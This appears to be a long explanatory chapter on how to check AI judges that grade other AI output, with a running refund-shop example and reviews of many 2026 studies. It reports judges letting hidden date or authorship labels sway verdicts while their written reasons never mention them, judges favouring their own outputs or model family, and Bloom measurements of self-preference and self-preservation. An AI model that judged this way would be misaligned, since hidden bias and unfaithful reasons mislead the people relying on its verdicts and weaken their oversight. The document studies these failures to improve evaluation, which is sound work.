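GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions. It chose the first answer in 72 pairs when that answer was labelled newer, and in 42 when it was labelled older. The shift rate was therefore 72 − 42 = 30 points. This rate measures the net movement towards the newer label, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 35 verdicts had moved towards the newer label and 5 towards the older one, the rate would still be 30, although 40 verdicts had changed. Ordinary retest noise should mostly cancel out too, but with only 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could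 still be chance.

On short stories, the shift towards newer labels was 16 points for GPT-4o. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, it was 16 points on factual answers and 4 on stories. Both judges also preferred work labelled as human to work labelled as machine-written, with a shift on stories of 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. Neither judge mentioned a label in any explanation. They wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

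*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The two papers share three authors and many of their GPT-4o figures, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but it does show how much judges differ. These are its results for stories.

| Judge | Shift towards "new" | Mentions date | Shift towards "educated" | Mentions education |
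|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% | 8 points | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 points | 1% | 19 points | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 points | 0% | 35 points | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 points | 5% | 74 points | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 14 points | 0% | 46 points | 5.5% |

The labels nearly decided the verdict for some judges. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points towards stories labelled as new, but it never mentioned the date.

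The paper's title is too strong for the factual questions, where two judges often did mention the labels. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its explanations and the date in 57%, compared with 58% and 46% for Gemma-3-27B. Their verdicts still shifted by 32 and 37 points towards the newer label, so mentioning the date did not stop them from using it. It is also debatable whether using the date was wrong. The prompt asked which answer was better in correctness and clarity, and an explanation of a scientific question from 1950 may well be out of date, though this argument is weaker for stories. The test would have been cleaner if the specification had ruled out such evidence.

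An explanation can also mention something that made little or no difference to the verdict. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma-3-27B in 25%, but their verdicts showed net shifts of 3 points and zero, respectively. Gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no judge mentioned them. A checker who read only the explanations would have accused Qwen and Gemma of an ethnic bias that the verdicts don't show, and would have missed Claude 3 Haiku's strong preference for newer stories.

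### Stable verdicts, unstable reasons

If a judge's stated reason produced its verdict, a judge that repeated the verdict should usually repeat the reason too. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this with two mock human-resources tools, one that wrote performance reviews and one that wrote career statements. Four judge models, from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked 320 outputs against yes/no criteria. Each judge checked every output 90 times and gave a reason each time.

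The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. A program compared the reasons by extracting the key part of each one, such as a number or a quotation, and grouping those that were nearly identical. The stability of the reasons is the share of runs in the largest group.

| Criterion | Stability of the reasons |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| The career statement feels action-oriented | 35% |
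| The review avoids corporate jargon | 76% |
| The career statement has a punchy slogan | 83% |
| The review cites at least two project examples | 96% |
| The review contains a required phrase about growth | 99% |

The word-count result is the most damaging. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the review both times because both numbers are under 200, but at most one of them can be right. If the program extracted the counts correctly, at least four-fifths of them must have been wrong, on average. The verdict stays stable only when the review's length is well away from the limit. A judge that miscounts by ten words would begin to make mistakes on a review of 195 or 205 words, with no warning in its earlier record.

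The low figures for matters of taste are weaker evidence. One run might call a career statement action-oriented because it uses "transform" and another because it uses "lead", and both reasons are sound if both words are there. The grouping was also strict enough to separate a count of 155 words from one of 156, so it may have counted some rewordings as different reasons. Shergadwala recommends using programs to check whatever they can verify and AI judges only for the rest. For the shop, software would calculate the refund deadline from the delivery date, and the judge would check only whether the reply states it.

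### Does the reason support the verdict?

A reason can also contradict the verdict it comes with. For example, the refund judge might write that a reply promises 14 days although the policy allows 30, and then pass the reply on the deadline criterion. A checker can tell that something is wrong without a human label.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used GPT-OSS-120B to look for such contradictions in the output of two smaller judges, GPT-OSS-20B and the very small Qwen2.5-3B. They gave it the response, the criterion, and the judge's critique and verdict, and had it check whether the critique supported the verdict. The judges graded medical and scientific answers from two models, making eight combinations of judge, answering model and subject.

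In seven of the eight combinations, the judge's verdict and critique were more consistent when the verdict came first than when the critique did. Verdicts given first were also the most accurate in five of the eight, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that starting with a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

The greater consistency, which they count as a sign of better judgement, shows only that the judge can write a critique to fit its verdict. A judge that has already written "pass" can make its critique agree, whatever produced the verdict. The output format in Marioriyad and colleagues' tests also put the choice before the reason. Low consistency is more informative, because a critique and a verdict that conflict can't both be right.

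In the same study, Zhang and colleagues asked each judge to apply a conservative, a neutral and a permissive rule for deciding whether a response met a criterion, and they counted the judge as robust if its verdict stayed the same under all three. That is reasonable for a clear case. But if the shop's specification says that doubtful promises must fail, a doubtful reply should pass under the permissive rule and fail under the conservative one. A judge that ignored the rule and never changed its verdict would still get a perfect score for robustness. The expected verdict for each case therefore has to come from the specification before the test begins.

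### Faulty pairs and old judges

A counterfactual test is unreliable if its edit fails to make the intended change or accidentally makes another one. If the checker asks a model to make a curt reply friendlier, the model may tell the customer to "take all the time you need", which contradicts the deadline. The judge would then be right to change its verdict. Tests that reverse the criteria can also be unreliable, because two statements can look like opposites even though both could be false.

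The shop can guard against this by keeping its edits as small as possible and having people who know the policy label both versions of each reply, without telling them which one was edited or what result to expect. It should drop any pair for which their labels don't match the intended change, and report how many it dropped. Changing a number in the policy is safer than asking a model to rewrite the reply, because less can go wrong.

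The published results are also weak evidence of how the best current judges behave. Uyar, like Bagaria and colleagues, tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old. Kim and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, whose drop after the scale reversal ranged from zero on one benchmark to 15.5 points on another. That suggests the problem persists, but sensitivity to reversed scales doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would overlook a changed refund policy. Strong judges apply clear criteria well on ordinary cases, and they may well pass the policy test too.

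The shop can test this with only 300 calls to the judge, grading both versions of each of 50 pairs three times. If the verdict changes as it should in 45 of the 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a judge that mostly uses the policy from one that ignores it.

### What a checker can learn from a written reason

A written reason contains claims that the checker can verify. If the refund judge writes that a reply offers to pay the postage, the checker can look for that offer in the reply. The checker can also see whether the reason refers to one of the three declared criteria. If the judge writes that it failed a reply for its cold tone, then according to that reason it has departed from the specification, although the reply may still deserve to fail for something else. A person should review any case where the reason contradicts the verdict.

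A reason can be true, relevant and consistent with the verdict without having produced it. Well-argued explanations therefore can't replace counterfactual tests, and a regulator or customer who receives only the explanations has not seen evidence that the judge follows its criteria.

The checker can, however, use the explanation to choose which test to run. Suppose the judge fails a reply and says that the deadline is wrong. The checker corrects the deadline, changes nothing else and submits the reply again. If the judge now passes it, the deadline made a difference, as the judge said. If the judge fails it again and cites another fault, the checker can correct that too. If the judge still fails a reply that the people who know the policy consider correct on all three criteria, the reasons it gave do not account for its verdict.

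## Who should check the judge, and how independent must they be?

The shop's staff are well placed to test the refund judge, but they wrote the rubric, chose the model and want the chatbot to succeed. How far others can trust their tests depends on two kinds of independence: independence of error, which means the checkers tend to be right where the judge is wrong, and independence of interest, which means they gain nothing from a favourable result.

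A checker with no stake in the result can still make the same mistakes as the judge, and one who avoids those mistakes can still have a stake. An outside auditor who regrades the replies with the judge's own model has nothing to gain from the result but will repeat many of the judge's mistakes, while an employee who labels the replies without seeing the verdicts may catch those mistakes but has a reason to keep quiet about them.

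### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What it can catch | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Deadlines that don't fit the delivery date, invented quotations, missing database queries | Very low once someone has written it | Anything that needs interpretation; a bug affects every case |
| Human experts | Vague promises, unanswered questions, faults in the criteria themselves | High | Fatigue, disagreement, too few cases to find rare faults |
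| A second AI model | Random slips, reasons that contradict the verdict | Low | Mistakes that both models make |
| An outside organisation | Samples, rubrics or pass marks that suit the insiders | High, and it needs access | Poor knowledge of the business; pressure from whoever pays it |

An outside organisation still has to check the judge with code, experts or AI models, so its main advantage is having less stake in the result.

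Code should check whatever it can settle, as Shergadwala recommended. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, apply this principle to judges that grade AI answers about the news, using an AI model only for steps that need judgement. Ordinary code adds up the scores and applies deductions, so people can inspect both steps. But code also repeats its mistakes, as the program in Verma and colleagues' study did when it scored the order of steps.

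People can interpret a vague promise and notice that a criterion is badly written, but they are slow. They took about 12 minutes per case to label RuVerBench. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had AI models judge 5,003 pairs of outputs and criteria, for between 6 cents and about $20 per model. Its texts were much shorter than RuVerBench's, which exaggerates the difference, but it still helps explain why developers check one model with another.

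### Two checkers with the same mistakes

Suppose the judge and a second model each err on 10% of yes/no verdicts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the share on which both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each. With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Judge's errors that the checker catches | Agreement between them |
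|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 91% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

The more errors a checker shares with the judge, the more often the two agree and the less useful the checker is. A team that replaces its checker might see agreement rise from 82% to 91% and think the new one is better, even though it misses more than half of the judge's errors. The team can discover this only with labels from another source, such as people. If people label 200 replies and find that the judge and the checker are each wrong on 20, both would be wrong on about 2 of the same replies if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on 11, the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

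Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges built in different ways make different mistakes. They studied two "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. In September and October 2026, they compared these with three cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets scored mostly on graded scales. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on those 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The language models repeated the Decider's most confident errors in 86.5% of verdicts.

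Some repetition would happen by chance, especially if all the judges are harsh. To estimate how much, the researchers measured how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label. This predicted repetition rates of 50.3% for Jev's errors and 47.9% for the Decider's. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors nearly as often, at 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider. Shared training may be one cause, since the Decider's training code uses labels from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three judges.

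The 96% figure probably overstates how often judges share real mistakes. An "error" here is any verdict that differs from the human label, and the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several human raters. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. The refund judge gives yes/no verdicts, and on HealthBench's yes/no criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with 24.8% expected by chance. A checker like that would catch just over half of the first judge's confident errors.

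The leading models in Peng and colleagues' study shared a smaller proportion of their errors, 16% to 21%. Two judges that each err independently on 10% of cases would share about 5% of their combined errors, so if Peng and colleagues measured overlap this way, those models' errors were still correlated. The overlap clearly varies between tasks, and choosing a second model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. Adding more models may not solve the problem either. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of several judges, it was never clearly more accurate than the best single judge.

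### Meta-judges

A second model can also examine the first judge's verdict instead of grading the output from scratch. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) calls such a model a meta-judge. A meta-judge receives the original prompt, the output and the verdict, often along with the judge's reasons and the rubric. Depending on the design, it scores the verdict, picks the best of several verdicts or writes a new one.

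The results Silva and colleagues collect are encouraging but mixed. In Li et al., several meta-judges scored each verdict and discarded those below a threshold, which raised precision by over 15% on JudgeBench, a test set for judges. Precision is the share of accepted verdicts that are correct, so a meta-judge can raise it by discarding doubtful cases, which someone else then has to decide. Ma et al. found that meta-judges were about as consistent as single judges under bias tests, with modestly less position bias. Silva and colleagues list shared bias, cost and sensitivity to the prompt among the unsolved problems.

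Some designs have no independence at all. Wu et al. had one model write answers, judge them and then judge its own judgements, and trained it on the results. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. This may be a good way to train a model, but a model that misreads the refund policy is likely to misread it in all three roles.

For the refund judge, it seems safer for the second model to grade each reply before it sees the judge's verdict and reasons. It can then check the claims in those reasons. If it sees the reasons first, a fluent argument may persuade it to accept a wrong verdict.

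### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also share mistakes with the system it grades if both come from the same developer or learned from similar text. It might then grade that system too generously, a bias called self-preference.

AI models can favour themselves when one of the options they are choosing between is their own. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for measuring how often a model shows a given behaviour. One of its tests counts how often a model favours itself in a subjective decision. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 43% of conversations, and most of OpenAI's GPT models did so in 53% to 61%. When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, its rate fell, mainly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

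Hiding the author's name may not be enough to prevent self-preference when a judge grades text. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite research that traces this bias partly to how familiar a text is to the judge, and a familiar style remains when the name is gone. In their own study, they compared two small models that coach dental hygiene students, one of them from the Qwen family, and included a Qwen model among the judges. They also tested whether judges favoured the source of the coaches' training data, which a Claude model had written. No judge met their criterion for either kind of favouritism. But they had no expert scores, and they treat the result as a failure to detect bias, not as proof that there was none.

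### Separating the grader from the work

If a judge from company A scores A's chatbot higher than another company's, the judge may be biased or A's chatbot may be better. Human scores for the same replies help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the average scores out of 10 are as follows.

| Grader | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge from company A | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

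The judge is harsher than the people by 1.25 points on average. Both rate chatbot A as better, so some of its lead is probably real. The extra 1.5 points that the judge gives A need another explanation, possibly self-preference.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, turn this reasoning into a regression that also measures uncertainty. The authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Their basic model is

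φ = β₀ + β₁·G + β₂·M

G is +1 for an AI judge and −1 for a person, and M is +1 for answers from model A and −1 for answers from model B. The result, φ, is a position on a continuous scale, which cut-off points divide into scores from 1 to 10. A φ between the third and fourth cut-offs, for example, gives a score of 4. The AI judge and the person differ in severity by 2β₁, and the two models differ in quality by 2β₂. To look for self-preference, the researchers add a term, β₃, for each combination of grader and model. They can also add the length of the answer, in case a judge that seems to favour its own family really favours long answers.

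Their example follows an imaginary researcher, Florence, who grades two models' answers to 50 questions, 100 answers in all, and has an AI judge grade them too. The regression shows that the judge is harsher than Florence and that model A is better. When she adds a second AI judge from model B's family, the estimates suggest self-preference but are too uncertain to settle the question. In a later example with four repeated questions, the graders' agreement is below zero on Krippendorff's α. Agreement rises substantially once the regression removes each grader's average severity, so most of the disagreement came from graders using the scale differently. This kind of disagreement is easier to repair, because a team can adjust for a judge that is consistently two points too harsh but not for an erratic one.

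All these data are simulated, so the paper demonstrates the method but reports no findings about real judges. The same is true of the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, advises assessing a judge on the specific task it will do, so even a real result from one task might not carry over to another. The method also needs a trusted reference. If the only graders are two AI judges that each prefer a different chatbot, the regression can show that they differ but not which one is biased.

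### Who gains from the result?

Anthropic's Bloom is a useful test case for how far a developer can validate its own judge. The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly a model shows a behaviour, such as sabotage. After finishing the judge's instructions, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared 11 judge models with their labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had 0.47. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge refining the instructions by studying the Claude models' mistakes, which probably helped those models.

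With 40 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the rank correlation of 0.86 is roughly 0.74 to 0.92. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. A judge that scored everything two points too high would put more conversations over Bloom's usual threshold of 7 without lowering its correlation much. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, and they found that Opus 4.1 agreed best with people on the low and high scores.

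They also ran a test in which they knew roughly what to expect. They instructed models to act out ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from ordinary ones on nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read those conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

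This is careful work, but Anthropic built the tool, wrote the labels and used its own model to judge 16 models from several companies, and the Claude models came out best overall. That ranking may be right, and not every result was favourable to Claude. Opus 4.1 gave itself a rate of 85% on self-preservation, one of the worst behaviours to score highly on. But an overall correlation with human labels can't show whether the judge is more lenient towards Claude models. Checking for that would require labelled conversations from several companies' models and a comparison like the one in the table above.

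Goldfarb and colleagues argue that better methods cannot fully solve this problem. They say a company can't credibly evaluate its own AI, just as it can't audit its own accounts, because the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity. Regulators can require evaluations but rarely have the expertise to design them, so Goldfarb and colleagues want independent experts to set the standards and calibrate the judges. The lead authors work at Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they also have an interest in the conclusion.

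Their own results are better evidence for using experts than for needing outsiders. Two experts labelled sources cited in AI answers about the news and agreed on the type of source with a Krippendorff's α of 0.83. An AI judge calibrated to expert labels then reached a kappa of 0.79 in detecting bad sources, while a Claude agent without that guidance reached 0.03. But the unguided agent had to invent its own rubric from a minimal description, without knowing what the experts counted as a bad source, so the comparison mostly shows that a model can't guess undeclared criteria. Even the calibrated judge's scores for whole answers correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

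An outside evaluator can also be harder to check than an inside one. Bloom is open source, so a sceptic can run it with a different judge and new labels. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards and methods but keep their test sets private, because AI companies could otherwise tune their products to the tests. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the public then has to trust Forum AI's labels.

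How independent the checker's interests must be therefore depends on who relies on the judge. If the refund judge only helps the shop improve its drafts, staff who label replies blind are probably enough, since the shop itself bears the consequences of any mistakes. If the shop cites the judge's pass rate to a regulator, an outsider should choose the sample, hold the labels and be free to publish the result. Without that freedom, an outside check can lose much of its value, as METR recognised when it warned against treating its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight.

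### What official guidance asks

The most specific official text on AI judges is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, and the document offers best practice to third-party evaluators. It asks them to:

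- decide explicitly whether to automate the grading, since automation can favour whatever is easy to score;
- validate the judge "against human judgements on a representative sample";
- check the judge for bias and calibration;
- use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for all the systems they compare;
- weigh an AI judge, whose verdicts can vary between runs, against a grader that follows fixed rules;
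- record each change to the rubric and keep the judge's full logs, with the model version and settings.

Evaluators may also use several judges or rubrics, measure the agreement between them, and combine a few human labels with many AI verdicts in a statistical estimate. These are suggestions. Agreement between judges should not replace the human sample, because the evidence shows that judges can make the same errors.

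The document sets no minimum sample size and no accuracy that a judge must reach. It contains no advice against using a judge from the same developer as the system being judged. It mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, which is what Bloom measures. An evaluator could follow all of it and still use a judge that misses most forbidden promises, as long as they reported this.

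The network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the guidance as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March, and the network was still linking to the draft in July. The draft underlies the network's principle of comparability, under which a grader should stay the same across the systems an evaluator compares.

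### Screening judges without labels

Human labels are expensive, so it makes sense to eliminate bad judges before asking experts to label anything. DeShong and colleagues propose a six-stage process and have carried out the first five stages. In these, they decide what to measure and leave factual checks to code, look for unusable scores, compare cheap local judges with two commercial ones, test for favouritism, and check whether changing the judge changes which of the judged systems is chosen. In the sixth stage, experts would grade the outputs without seeing the judges' scores.

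Their trial used five judges, seven measures and the two dental coaching models. The early stages exposed faults that average scores had hidden. Some of one coach's answers were cut off, and one commercial judge flagged invented facts that no other judge found. The other coach led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but its lead was not clear enough to meet the researchers' rule and depended partly on the cut-off answers. A team that looked only at the 29 wins might have been far too confident in choosing that coach.

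The comparison between judges is less demanding than it sounds. A local judge is kept for a measure if its agreement with the commercial judges is not distinguishable from their agreement with each other. With few test cases, the uncertainty is so large that almost any judge meets this condition, so more judges pass in smaller studies. DeShong and colleagues themselves warn that a pass is not evidence of equivalence.

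Agreement with respected judges is also poor evidence that a judge is accurate. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot answers, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people. So the one commercial judge that reported invented facts may have been wrong, or it may have been the only one to notice them. Screening without labels can rule out a judge that contradicts itself or returns broken scores, but it can't show that the remaining judges apply their criteria.

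### Who checks the checker?

A chain of checks on an AI judge can end in labels that people fixed beforehand, in code, or in observed outcomes, none of which changes with the verdicts of the judge being tested. If each check were just another opinion, every checker would need its own checker and the chain would never end.

Each of these can fail. Labels depend on who wrote them, and Goldfarb and colleagues accept that another panel of equally qualified experts might produce different ones. Code can apply the wrong rule, for example by counting the 30 days from dispatch when the policy counts them from delivery. Outcomes, such as complaints and disputed refunds, arrive late and miss many errors. A customer who is wrongly told that she has 14 days to return a jacket may keep it and never complain. If customers never see the drafts that the judge fails, their complaints can't be used to find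 drafts that were wrongly failed.

It helps that these sources tend to fail in different ways. When Bloom found no difference on self-promotion, it seemed to have missed something, given the planted instruction. Reading the conversations showed that the mistake was to assume the ordinary model would behave differently.

Each check can also cover fewer replies than the one before. If the refund judge grades 10,000 replies a month, a second model might regrade 1,000 of them, staff might label 200, and another employee might label 50 of those without seeing the first labels. When the employees' labels differ, the owner of the specification decides what the policy means. Anyone who still disagrees is arguing about what the shop's rule should be, which no further check on the judge could settle.

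## What makes a judge drift?

Judge drift is a change over time in how a judge scores work of the same quality under the same declared criteria. A judge that once passed all its tests can later agree less with human labels for several reasons, not all of which count as drift. Someone may have replaced the model behind the judge or edited its rubric or prompt. The system being judged may have changed so much that its work no longer resembles the sample used to validate the judge. Or the judge may be unchanged, but the people whose labels define the right answer now label differently.

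| What changes | Example from the refund shop | Is it judge drift? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider retires the judge's model and the shop moves to its successor | Yes, if verdicts on the same replies change |
| The rubric or prompt | An engineer rewords the deadline criterion | Yes, if the criterion means the same and verdicts change; if its meaning changes, the shop has a new standard |
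| The judged system | A new chatbot makes subtler mistakes, which the judge misses | No, because the judge would have missed them in January too |
| The human standard | Staff become stricter about vague promises | No, because only the labels have moved |

Replacing a judge's model can count as drift, even though the successor could be called a different judge. The shop still has one release gate that uses one rubric, and the people who rely on its verdicts may not know that the model has changed.

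### A new model behind the judge

Companies replace models quickly. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, notes that Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. To test how such updates affect a judge's scores, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had each of 12 judges score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models.

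| Update | Change in average score, out of 1,000 | Weighted kappa with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

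The judge's severity changed in all five model updates by more than chance could explain. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have lowered a school's average score by 133 points, even if its pupils wrote equally well in both years.

Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five updates. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that the drift would be "silent", with severity changing while agreement stayed about the same. The result for the fifth update, Llama, was inconclusive. Llama's scores went from 30 points above the human average to 40 points below it, so the old and new judges were about equally far off, which may be why kappa barely moved.

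The failed prediction is only partly reassuring. Weighted kappa falls when a judge's scores are all too high or too low, but such an offset doesn't affect correlation. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5, the correlation with human scores rose slightly, so a team that tracked only correlation would have concluded that the new judge was a little better.

Drift can also be an improvement. Nova Lite scored essays 148 points below the human average, and its successor scored them only 23 points below. Anyone comparing scores from before and after that update would still be misled.

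Sunkavalli ran all the judges through one hosting platform, so the shifts may partly come from changes in the platform's software. Partway through the study, the provider classed Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and blocked access to it, so a team that wants to keep its old judge may not be able to.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided the hosting problem by downloading the models and using fixed copies. To check the common assumption that newer judges are harsher, they tested three updates on research proposals derived from machine-learning conference papers.

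They describe a judge's score for a piece of work x as

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists how well the work does on each criterion, w lists the weight of each criterion, b shifts every total by the same amount, and g converts the total to the scoring scale. An update can change each part separately. If only b changes, the judge becomes harsher or more lenient but ranks the work in the same order. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin.

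A change in the weights w can change the ranking, as in the earlier example where swapping the weights on completeness and concision changed the winner. If g becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost everything the same score.

The three updates had different effects. The last column shows how much more the top-scoring 30% of proposals changed between versions than between two runs of the same version.

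| Update | Average score, in standard deviations | Gap between sound and flawed proposals | Extra change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, could be chance | 1.00 to 3.92 | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 14 points |

Newer judges were not uniformly harsher. Gemma's update reordered the proposals more than any other model's, but its average score hardly changed because the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, which largely cancelled out. The new version also tracked human reviewers' scores better than any of the other five models.

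Mistral's new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so it could no longer distinguish between most of them. 59% of the top 30% also changed, but this is much weaker evidence of a broken judge. The old version was so erratic that 38% of its own selection changed when Zhang and Yang ran it again. The new version's selection depended mostly on how they broke ties, because at most 7% of proposals could score above the common value. Their later analysis of the same update implies a total change of about 34%, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the 59%.

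Mistral's written reasons gave no sign of the fault. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The fault lay in converting its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores. On code reviews, the same new version used a normal range of scores, though it was much more lenient than its predecessor. An update can therefore narrow a judge's range of scores on one kind of work but not on another.

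Such shifts may occur because the newer model has more knowledge. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, and this hardly narrowed the gap between them. But those facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses human reviewers had identified, so the newer models may still have had more knowledge of what mattered.

A newer or larger model isn't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax models. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up brought a robust gain in accuracy.

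### The largest shifts so far

In Guo's November 2026 study, 20 current frontier models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using its official form, which has a rating from 1 to 4. On the main sample of 24 papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 82% a rating of 3 or 4, the accept side of the scale. The share was 46% for Opus 4.7, 54% for 4.8, 17% for 5 and 12% for 5.5. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their ratings.

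The accept share fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn papers, and by 53 points from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers. Repeating a review with the same model rarely changed the decision, so noise can't explain these drops. The accept share for OpenAI's models stayed between 0% and 29%. Zhang and Yang also found GPT-5.5 stricter than GPT-5.4. So recent updates have often made frontier models harsher, though the open models show that this is not a rule.

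Declaring the expected acceptance rate did not help. When Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should receive a 3 or 4, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A judge that sees one paper at a time can't meet a quota exactly, but both versions missed it by a wide margin, in opposite directions.

The versions also differed much more in severity (how many papers they accepted) than in how they ranked papers. On 57 further papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeat runs of a single version, so there was some reordering too.

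Guo then separated writing a critique from scoring it by removing scores and recommendations from both versions' critiques and having each version rate them all. Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the accept share by 35 points, and by the same amount when a third model did the scoring. In a standardised form, the newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and the older ones 12. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older version's.

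If that check is right, Opus 5.5 is harsher partly because it finds more real faults. This is still drift, since the papers and the form are the same, and a pass mark chosen for Opus 4.6 would now fail most of the papers it used to pass. The study can't yet show which version judges better, but Guo has registered tests against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

### Edits to the rubric or prompt

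Editing a judge's prompt can change its verdicts as much as switching to a new model can. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a method for detecting drift by keeping the same judge model but giving it a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when unsure between two. The refund shop would have a new standard if it announced such a rule, but if an engineer added the rule without telling anyone, the judge would no longer match the shop's declared criteria, and the shop would see drift.

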